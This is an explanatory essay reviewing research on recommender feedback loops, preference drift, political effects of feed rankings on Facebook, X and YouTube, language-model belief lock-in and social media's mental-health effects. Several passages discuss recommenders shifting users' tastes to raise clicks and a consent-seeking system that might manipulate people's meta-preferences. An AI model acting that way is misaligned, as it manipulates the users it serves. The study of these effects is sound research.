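The urn model holds users' tastes fixed while the data change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) lets tastes change too. In its simulation, a user's interest in an item shifts slightly after each showing, depending on whether the user clicked. The paper distinguishes a filter bubble, in which a system shows a narrow selection, from an echo chamber, in which repeated exposure strengthens or weakens the user's interest. It proves that, under fairly mild conditions, if the system keeps showing an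 item forever, there is no limit to how far the user's interest in it will move from its starting value.

The study compared five ways of choosing items over 5,000 steps. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's interests caused faster drift than systems that had to learn them. The fastest drift came from always choosing the items whose appeal grew most with exposure, a strategy that also maximizes clicks in the long run. Random recommendations caused the slowest drift, but they still caused some, which complicates Carroll and colleagues' use of random recommendations to represent natural change.

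Jiang and colleagues suggest a steady supply of new items so that the system never has to show any one item too often. A news site has such a supply, but a shop with a fixed range may not. Their model also leaves out boredom, which works in the opposite direction, as when people tire of a hit song they have heard too often.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show how badly drift can corrupt the feedback. They represent a person's taste and each item as arrows of length 1. The person's liking for an item is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Each time the person consumes an item they like, their taste turns towards it, and it turns further the more they like it. If x is the liking before an item is shown and x′ the liking afterwards, then

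1/x′² − 1 = (1/x² − 1)/(1 + η)²

where η (eta) measures how impressionable the person is. Take η = 0.1 and an item that the person barely likes, at 0.2, and show them nothing else:

| Times shown | Liking for the item | Agreement with original taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

After 40 showings, the ratings are almost perfect, and the person's taste has little in common with what it was. Any item the person didn't dislike would have led to high ratings, which is why Dean and Morgenstern call maximizing ratings "almost trivial" in this model. They are more interested in whether a service can please people without changing their tastes. It can do so by mixing items whose effects on taste roughly cancel out, if the catalogue is varied enough and the service knows the person's original taste. Under some conditions, it can also infer that original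 taste from the person's reactions, even though each recommendation changes their taste slightly.

This is how a consumer feed can fail the requirement that a system not corrupt its own feedback. In the table above, every round of retraining would seem to confirm that the service was improving. The incentive to change users has the same effect. In the example with content A and B, the user clicks 90% of the time on the second visit, which looks like excellent performance in the log whether the content is a composer's music or a slot machine.

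Creators also adapt to the ranker. Politicians in the United States learned to be less civil because uncivil posts attracted more attention, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. This adaptation can change what people see even if their tastes stay fixed, because it changes what is available to recommend. It is hard to detect with an ordinary A/B test because both groups see content from the same creators, so a change in what creators make affects both.

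### Do real services narrow people's choices?

The Music Lab experiment of 2006 is a real counterpart to the urn. Listeners could see what others had chosen, and Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) recount in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that small social cues could build on themselves and produce arbitrary hits. But recommending by past popularity is about the simplest thing a service can do, and researchers disagree about what happens when recommendations are personal. A common claim, called the "diversity paradox", is that each person's choices become more varied while the population's choices become more alike, because everyone discovers the same new things.

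Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, argue that recommenders only appear to make each person's consumption more varied. They built a simulation from the purchases of about 1,000 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music site. Each simulated user followed the recommender with a fixed probability and otherwise chose alone, and the recommender retrained on the results at regular intervals. At the end of the runs, users who followed recommendations more often had more varied consumption, as the paradox predicts. But individual variety fell over time within every run.

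The recommender may not be causing the decline in variety. Barlacchi and colleagues report that the rate at which users follow recommendations mainly affects how much variety there is, not how it changes over time. Even without recommendations, their simulated users narrow their choices by drawing 80% of their options from items that are popular with everyone or that they have often chosen before. The simulation would therefore probably lose variety with a weak recommender too.

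Data from real services are mixed. A review of earlier work by Netflix researchers says personalized recommendations in a Spotify experiment spread total consumption over more items, while Barlacchi and colleagues list the same experiment among those in which individual listening became less varied. These findings can both be true, in a reversal of the diversity paradox, because people can each settle into a narrower niche while the niches differ more from one another. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film-rating site MovieLens in which users watched a narrower range of films over time, but the study couldn't show whether this would have happened anyway.

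The largest experiment, reported in Aridor, Chou and colleagues' *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), covered 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender that Netflix had at the start, while the other received every improvement the engineers released. The improvements moved plays from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, whereas one might expect the hits to grow if popularity fed on itself. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all titles, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Subscribers with the improved recommender played 0.62% more in total and 1.2% more distinct titles.

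Aridor and colleagues attribute this to how much data the recommender has. A recommender that knows little about a person's taste falls back on popular titles, and a better one does so less often. The urn model therefore describes an immature system better than a mature one. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, because even a good model has too little data on those titles.

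All the authors worked for Netflix. The effects are small, and the experiment compared one recommender with a slightly better one rather than with no recommender. Two months is also a short time for a taste to form. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that any improvement in a recommender must push people towards the same few items.

Luo and colleagues observed a feedback loop on a large short-video platform. The platform wanted people to sleep more, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it gave extra prominence to short clips of celebrities telling viewers to rest. It chose at random which users would get the boost. During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

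According to the authors, the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. Because it seldom showed them any, it collected few clicks that could have corrected the error. The campaign supplied those clicks, and the recommender learned from them to recommend more celebrity videos. On this account the campaign revealed an existing taste, although the records would look similar if the campaign had created it. Either way, the recommender learned how to increase use from a campaign meant to reduce it. A test that ended with the campaign would not have measured use in the weeks that followed.

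### Have feeds made people more extreme?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of Carroll's paper, makes a much stronger claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He writes that social media systems designed to maximize clicks already do so by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable". He argues that people with extreme political views are easier to predict and that the systems therefore push people towards extremes, and he includes the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

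An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage and asks for evidence. Its author accepts that a sufficiently advanced system would behave this way, but doubts that current ones do. The author argues that changing people is hard, and that any gain from it would probably be lost in the noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The author adds that introducing someone to a new channel may make their next click easier to predict without changing what they want.

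Russell's argument needs some correction before anyone can test it. A system that maximizes only the next click would choose content A in the example above, so it has no incentive to change users. The argument requires either a system that also maximizes later clicks, which Facebook has at least experimented with for its notifications, or a company that tracks later clicks itself. If engineers try hundreds of ranking changes and keep those that bring people back over several months, they may select the ones that alter users, even if no model plans ahead. The argument also depends on whether extreme users click more, not simply on how predictable they are, because someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the company nothing.

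Researchers have studied YouTube most closely, because critics accused it of leading viewers down "rabbit holes" of ever more extreme videos. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on problematic content in YouTube's recommendations, points out that most early studies started from a chosen video and followed the recommendations without a real viewing history. Later studies first trained automated accounts by having them watch particular kinds of video. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), Haroon and colleagues argue that such accounts trigger the personalization that real viewers experience and make it certain that any change comes from the recommender.

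*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two audits of YouTube with conflicting results. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 accounts and found a filter bubble that was most pronounced for right-leaning accounts. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 accounts, 60 for each of six political groups from far left to far right, and found that YouTube steered viewers away from political extremes.

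Unlike the other audits, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compares what the recommender suggests with what the viewer would have watched anyway. The researchers took the watch histories of 125 real people, most of them viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion.

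The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest viewers of partisan content. In a further test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but they stayed on the homepage for longer, and this delay increased with the length of the account's far-right history.

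This counts against the simple form of Russell's claim, at least for YouTube since it changed its recommender in 2019. It isn't decisive, because automated accounts have no opinions, so they can show where a recommender leads but not whether following it changes what people want. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap between real viewers and the automated accounts to the viewers' own preferences. But those viewers had been using YouTube for a while, and earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences. The data can't separate the effect of those recommendations from preferences the viewers already had, for the same reason that a recommender's own logs can't.

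To find out whether recommendations change people, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) questioned 8,883 people across four experiments using a copy of YouTube's interface, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In the first three experiments, people chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some got a balanced list of four suggestions, two from each side, while others got a slanted list, with three of the four from the same side as the video they had just watched. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to a sequence of videos that either became more extreme or did not.

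The slanted lists changed what people watched and how long they stayed. They had no detectable short-term effect on opinions about the two issues or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Since the lists were more slanted than YouTube's own, a strong immediate effect should have shown up. The first video, which the researchers assigned, did affect moderates, so the experiments could detect some persuasion.

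Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, susceptible groups. Both exceptions matter under the strict definition of low-stakes. People watched for 15 to 30 minutes, while the shift Russell describes would take months or years, which is the long-latency case. And a harm confined to one viewer in a thousand would barely change an average over 8,883 people, but it would affect two million people on a service with two billion users. Longer experiments on live feeds can detect such effects better, and one on X found political effects that outlasted the exposure.

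The evidence so far supports a modest version of the worry. Recommenders clearly change what people watch, which also changes the data the recommenders are trained on. They seem unlikely to quickly turn ordinary viewers into extremists. It is still unclear whether they slowly change what large numbers of people want, and a company's usual tests are badly suited to finding out.

### When everyone consults the same model

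Language models create a similar feedback loop. Developers train them on what people write and prefer, people read the answers, and some of what those people write next goes into training. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could leave a population with false beliefs that persist despite later evidence. A feed gives each person a different selection, but a chatbot mostly learns from all its users together, so the risk here is that everyone converges on the same beliefs.

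Their mathematical model has one chatbot and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number from noisy private evidence. The chatbot combines the users' beliefs and reports the result, and the users treat its answer as independent evidence. But the answer already contains their own opinions, so they count those twice, and then the chatbot learns from the inflated confidence. Let λ₁ be the weight that the chatbot gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the chatbot's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on the truth if

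(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

and is certain to miss it if the product is greater than 1.

The paper describes this condition as easy to exceed. With 100 users, values of λ₁ and λ₂ just above 0.1 are enough. But that depends on λ₁ staying fixed as users are added. If the chatbot instead divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, which means that people trust the chatbot more than themselves. Some people may, but that is a much stronger assumption. The paper acknowledges that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and a model's independent abilities work against lock-in.

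In one set of simulations, 100 copies of a small language model each held an opinion on a contested question and consulted an "authority", another copy whose only source was the group's opinions. The group converged near one extreme on all four questions tested. No new evidence entered the simulations, so it isn't surprising that nothing corrected the group's opinions.

The real-world evidence is weaker. The researchers analysed about 838,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT models, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what the people wrote. Variety turned downwards around each of three updates to the models, as the hypothesis predicts. Over the whole year, it fell for users of GPT-4 and rose for users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed downwards after updates, but only two of the results were statistically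 significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure what caused the drops. A new version may attract different tasks, and a narrower range of topics in people's messages doesn't mean they believe anything different.

### Which changes are objectionable?

A ban on preference shifts would stop a music service from introducing anyone to jazz. Carroll and colleagues recognize this and say they wouldn't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes the same. Their other standard is the change that would happen under random recommendations. This is easier to compute than to justify, because random videos aren't an especially natural baseline, and a shift can be welcome precisely because a good recommendation caused it.

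Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that analyzing causes cannot settle the matter, because the same cause can produce a change that one person welcomes and another resents. They would consult meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One of them dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them. A service that helped him do so would be changing his preferences as he wishes, and it would fail him if it kept mushrooms away because he never ordered them.

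People also have preferences about how they change. Most approve of changing through knowledge and experience they seek out, but object to someone else deliberately changing them without permission. Ashton and Franklin don't think manipulation has to be secret, since people can know exactly how a feed influences them and still be influenced by it.

They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent. If it could predict that a series of videos would change someone's tastes, it could tell them beforehand, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. In the example of content A and B, users would learn that B tends to grow on people and could decide whether that was a reason to try it or avoid it. Their decision would distinguish the composer from the slot machine, which clicks could not do.

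The proposal requires a prediction that nobody can yet make reliably for real users. A service could feasibly offer a simpler version, showing people the tastes it has inferred and asking which ones it should act on. Someone who watched three 1970s musicals with a visiting aunt could then say that those films don't count. The experimental feeds that let users choose how much weight to give different values do something similar.

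Answers of this kind are better evidence than clicks, because meta-preferences tend to be more stable than momentary tastes. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could manipulate people by first changing their meta-preferences and then obeying them. A system rewarded for obtaining consent would have an incentive to do this, though they leave open how easy it would be.

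## What have experiments on live feeds found about politics?

Researchers can't tell from a feed's records whether it has changed its users' politics, because people with strong views also choose strong content. They have to alter the feeds of randomly chosen users, leave other users' feeds alone and question both groups afterwards. For years this usually required help from the platforms, which they gave rarely and only to selected academics, as Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026). More recent teams have run experiments without the platforms' permission, by paying users to change a setting or by giving them a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear.

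### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran large experiments with outside academics around the 2020 US presidential election. It paid for the research but could not block publication, and it could reject a proposed design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. Three of the experiments each changed one feature of consenting users' feeds for three months.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. A second experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of some of its roughly 23,000 Facebook users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed some of their 23,377 Facebook users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared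 the users' politics. The table combines the results of these experiments with figures from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

| Change | Effect on the Facebook feed | Effect on use | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Political content up 15%, untrustworthy content up 69%, uncivil content down 43% | About a fifth less time | None detected |
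| No reshared posts | Political news down by more than half, untrustworthy content down 31% | Fewer clicks and reactions | None detected, but users knew less about the news |
| Fewer like-minded sources | Their share of the feed down from 54% to 36% | No significant change in time | None detected |

The like-minded experiment could detect a change in affective polarization as small as about 0.02 SD. Its estimated effects on seven of the eight political outcomes it measured were within 0.03 SD of zero, and none of 272 comparisons between subgroups was significant. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports another experiment from the same project, in which removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

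Nyhan and colleagues suggest some reasons. Politics and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, people also hear about politics from television and friends, and it is hard to change anyone's mind during a presidential campaign.

Critics have questioned whether the control group saw Facebook's usual algorithm. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, the usual algorithm would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological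 feed. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, but it suggests that the experiment tested the algorithm while it was showing less untrustworthy content than usual.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, raised another objection in Stars and Stripes (2023). By autumn 2020, she said, thousands of users had already joined very large groups, whose posts would flood a chronological feed too. Three years later, an experiment on X found evidence for a similar mechanism.

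### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this setting to run an experiment without the company's help. The polling firm YouGov recruited active US users, and the researchers paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. About a quarter of the 4,965 who finished had previously used the chronological feed.

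This let the researchers measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the other 3,759. The table shows how people who switched differed, in percentage points, from those who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
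| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

On questions about policy and current events, the effects of switching the algorithm on were all statistically significant, while none were for switching it off. Switching it on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index of all these questions. Switching it off had an estimated effect of 0.02 SD, which was not distinguishable from zero. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of a significant effect, because the group that could switch the algorithm off was three times as large as the group that could switch it on. Neither change had a detectable effect on party loyalty or affective polarization.

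Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, "For You" showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists, and it increased conservative content more than liberal content. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed after seven weeks, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so much of what had influenced them was still in their feeds.

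There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the main result. The researchers could see the follow lists of only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed, and had feed data for even fewer. But an experiment during the 2024 US election also suggests that follows matter. Researchers used quizzes with rewards to encourage young adults to follow certain video creators. Following progressive-minded creators moved their policy attitudes to the left, according to *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025).

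If Gauthier and colleagues are right, switching an algorithm off is a poor test of whether it did harm. Suppose an algorithm moves opinion by one point through the posts it selects today and by four points through the accounts it has led people to follow. Switching it on for a new user would eventually move their opinion by all five points. Switching it off would remove only the one point, because people would still follow those accounts, and a survey may well miss a change that small.

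The Meta studies may have missed an effect for this reason, but their results fit equally well with Facebook's algorithm having had no political effect. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of their change depended on how long someone had been on Facebook. If years of accumulated follows had been masking an effect, newer users might have reacted more.

The asymmetry on X could also come from differences between users who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed and those who hadn't. Those who had chosen it were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Weighting the two groups to look alike did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

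The effect's conservative direction is probably specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the shift was a by-product of ranking for engagement, which amplified whatever political content was already attracting attention. He argues that this could favour the other side on another platform.

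### Moving hostile posts up or down

Experiments with chronological feeds reveal little about what drives polarization because switching feeds changes many things at once. On Facebook, the switch reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these effects could have cancelled out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one type of content. A language model checked each political post on X for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence or distrust of the other side. If a post had at least four of these signs, a browser extension could move it in the user's feed.

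The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 American partisans completed it. Their feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. After that, some saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their control group, while others saw 23% more. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder.

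Piccardi and colleagues equate each of these effects with about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The true size is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, or from a few months to nearly six years of change. Oddly, a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. The added posts came from other participants' feeds, so they may have been more provocative than what the user normally saw.

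Anger rose or fell by about 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but a survey the day after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. The researchers did not test how long the change in feelings about the other party lasted.

The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though they say a larger study might find one. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version later published in *Science*, reports that people with the less hostile feed spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

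### Five alternative rankers over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects survive for longer and on other platforms. Their browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of volunteers from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants received either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives:

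- One ranker moved up posts and comments that expressed curiosity, compassion or reasoning.
- Another did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both sides to value.
- The last inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

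The researchers pooled all five rankers, as they had planned in advance, and found that affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of this came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would consider an improvement. Only the ranker that moved outrage down (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD) had significant effects on their own, but the estimates for the other three were also reductions.

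Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. The researchers don't know why X was different. If platforms had already tuned their feeds to maximize time spent, any change should have reduced it. The increase on X therefore suggests that a company can sometimes make a feed less divisive at no commercial cost.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mostly because of the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant, or that the rankers needed more testing with users. A designer who relied on users' reports of their experience would have rejected the ranker that reduced polarization most.

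These effects are easier to believe because they resemble those of Piccardi and colleagues, and the Meta studies' null results don't contradict them. The like-minded experiment could have detected a change of 0.03 SD in affective polarization, so its null result is probably not due to a lack of precision. But it selected posts by author, whether or not they were about politics, while most of the later rankers selected posts by content.

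### How much do a few hundredths matter?

A change of 0.03 SD is far too small for anyone to notice in themselves, but in a large population it can move many people past a given level of hostility. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020. If their hostility toward the other party follows a bell curve and a new ranking lowers everyone's by 0.03 SD, about 2.8 million people would move from above the old average to below it. The most hostile group, those more than two SD above the old average, would shrink by about 360,000 people, or 7%.

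Such numbers can easily mislead, because the 2.8 million people in this example were already next to the line and changed no more than everyone else. The calculation also assumes that everyone would respond like the desktop users who volunteered for a study, and that feeling slightly warmer has some consequence. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, and they acknowledge that other scholars see little connection between affective polarization and support for undemocratic behaviour.

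Stray and colleagues note that American polarization has risen by about 1.5 degrees every two and a half years, on average. This comparison describes the size of a single shift and doesn't mean that another six months with the same ranker would reverse another two and a half years of that rise.

The effect on X was about four times as large, at 0.12 SD, but it is harder to extrapolate to all users. About 21% of American adults, or 54 million people, say they use X, according to a Pew figure that the philosopher Belén Laspra cites for Science Media Centre Spain. The 4.7% figure can't be applied to all of them, because the experiment found that effect only among active users who had previously avoided the algorithm. Most users already had it switched on, so any shift in their views may have happened years earlier.

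Even so, the small size of these effects per person does little to support the common argument that feeds are low-stakes. A ranking change moves millions of people in the same direction, and a shift of a point or two in opinion can matter in a close election. None of these experiments has shown that a feed changed an election result, and party loyalty did not change on X.

### What experiments on individuals miss

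Each of these studies changed the feeds of at most tens of thousands of people, so their results leave out any effect that would occur only if a platform changed everyone's feed. Suppose seeing a calmer feed makes a user one degree warmer towards the other party. If the whole platform adopted the calmer ranking, politicians and friends might also post calmer things, adding another three degrees. In that case, the full launch would produce an effect of four degrees, but an experiment on individuals would measure only one.

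Experiments can miss harm in the same way. When a ranking encourages politicians to write uncivil posts, or a party rewrites its campaign to suit the feed, the posts and slogans reach both groups.

Facebook's changes to its algorithm made news less visible between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). If a newspaper loses readers this way and cuts its reporting, people who have never used Facebook lose that reporting too. Similarly, Laspra argues that journalists and politicians pick up topics on X and carry them into newspapers and parliamentary debates.

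Stray and colleagues expect these wider effects to strengthen the benefits of their rankers, partly because people who are less polarized share less polarizing posts. They also could not alter phone apps, where most social media use happens, so their estimates may be too low. Both arguments are plausible, but only a platform-wide change could test the first.

Simulation is one substitute for experiments on live feeds. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. They modeled which posts each user saw separately from which posts the user retweeted, then simulated a switch to a chronological feed. In the simulation, users retweeted less but spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different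 politicians and outlets overlapped more. A survey of individual attitudes, like the one in the Meta study, could have missed this change in the structure of the debate.

A weakness of the model is that its users never retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before, so they can't discover new activists through the algorithm and become regular followers. Gauthier and colleagues consider that process the most important.

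Another approach is to use open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and run working feeds. Condom-Tibau and colleagues see this as a way to experiment on a live platform without its owner's permission, and members of the Ranking Challenge team are building recommenders for Bluesky users. To measure the effects on creators, though, researchers would probably have to change the feeds of whole communities, so that creators had a reason to adapt.

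### Can a platform undo the effect?

A setting is low-stakes in the strict sense only if retraining corrects errors before they do irreversible damage. Some effects in these experiments seem to meet that requirement. The anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured had faded by the day after the experiment, so users' moods would probably recover quickly if a platform stopped promoting hostile posts.

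X can restore an old ranking formula within hours, but its users will still follow the accounts that the newer formula introduced them to. Retraining may even reinforce this change, because recommenders use follows as evidence of what people want. It is also hard to persuade people to reconsider whom they follow. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), a field experiment on people who followed sources of misinformation, found that nudges did not change whom they followed.

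Calling these effects irreversible would still be too strong. Users can unfollow accounts, and a platform could ask them which of its recommended accounts they want to keep. The experiment on X also switched each person's feed at most once. To learn how long the political effect lasts, researchers would need to switch the algorithm on for some people, switch it off again and question them months later.

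A company could easily miss an unwanted political effect. The effect on X took up to seven weeks to appear, whereas a typical A/B test lasts one or two. A longer test would not necessarily have helped, because three quarters of the users in the study already had the algorithm. X would most naturally test it on them by switching it off for a random group, but the half of the study that did this found no political effect.

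## How much harm have entertainment platforms done to their users and to others?

Critics sometimes accuse entertainment platforms of damaging political opinions, but more often of making people unhappy, wasting their time and, in the worst cases, contributing to deaths. Experiments can measure the average effect on thousands of users, but they can hardly ever detect rare disasters, which are usually uncovered by journalists, investigators or courts. A feed that does almost no harm on average could still fail the strict definition of low-stakes, which depends on the worst case.

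### Paying people to leave

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users about $100 each to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those who left became slightly happier but knew less about the news. After the payments stopped, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group. Before the 2020 election, a study of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, part of the same Meta project as the feed experiments, tested a six-week break and found smaller improvements.

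Luca Braghieri and colleagues studied Facebook's gradual opening to US colleges between 2004 and 2006. They compared students' answers to a health survey at colleges that already had Facebook with answers at colleges still waiting for it. Mental health worsened at colleges that got Facebook, by roughly a fifth as much as it does when people lose a job. The researchers think this was because students compared themselves unfavourably with one another.

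The table compares these results with those of a newer experiment in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026). Positive numbers mean that people felt better.

| Change | Effect on wellbeing or mental health (SD) |
|---|---|
| Facebook off for four weeks, 2018 | +0.09 |
| Facebook off for six weeks, 2020 | +0.06 |
| Instagram off for six weeks, 2020 | +0.04 |
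| Facebook arrives at a college, 2004–06 | −0.085 |
| Toxic posts hidden for six weeks | −0.15 |

The first four effects are small. A randomly chosen person who left Facebook in 2020 would be happier than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 52% of the time.

These studies also provide little evidence about recommenders, because they measure the harm of a whole product. Facebook had no news feed until September 2006, so the college study mostly concerns profiles and photos. Deactivating an account removes friends' messages, groups and event invitations along with the ranked feed. Optimizing the feed may account for most of the measured harm or hardly any of it.

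### A cleaner feed that made people feel worse

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues gave 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit a browser extension that changed only what they saw. For some users, it hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted more than a third of readers would call toxic, and the posts below moved up to fill the gap. For the rest, it hid either nothing or a similar share of harmless posts chosen at random.

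After six weeks, people with the cleaner feed reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect, so gaps in the feed alone didn't cause the increase.

Loneliness increased even more, by 0.34 SD. The harm was greater for people whose feeds came mostly from peers rather than big creators, and it was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers gather around topics. Most of the toxic political posts whose side could be identified came from the user's own side. The researchers infer that the extension had removed quarrels that users felt part of.

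The result needs to be replicated. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's shifts by 0.15 SD, at most about 6% of people cross any one threshold, which is half the observed rise. The researchers counted anyone who crossed the threshold on either of two questionnaires, which may explain part of the difference. If that doesn't fully explain the difference, either some people worsened much more than the average or the estimate is too high. The result is more credible because it was similar during and outside an election campaign, and because symptoms were still elevated six weeks after the main survey.

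Earlier experiments found that less hostile feeds made people warmer towards the other party. The same change may also worsen users' own mood. A company that optimized for its users' mood might then restore the toxic posts. That could hurt people who never read them, since Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite evidence that online hate speech contributes to violence against minorities. They don't regard their result as a case against moderation, and suggest labelling toxic posts or treating friends' posts more leniently than influencers' posts.

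### Using an app more than one wants to

People can also lose time to an app without becoming depressed. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 Android users. They paid one group to cut its social media use for three weeks and gave another a tool for setting its own daily limits. The first group still used social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. People in the second group weren't paid to cut back, but they set limits and reduced their use by about 16%.

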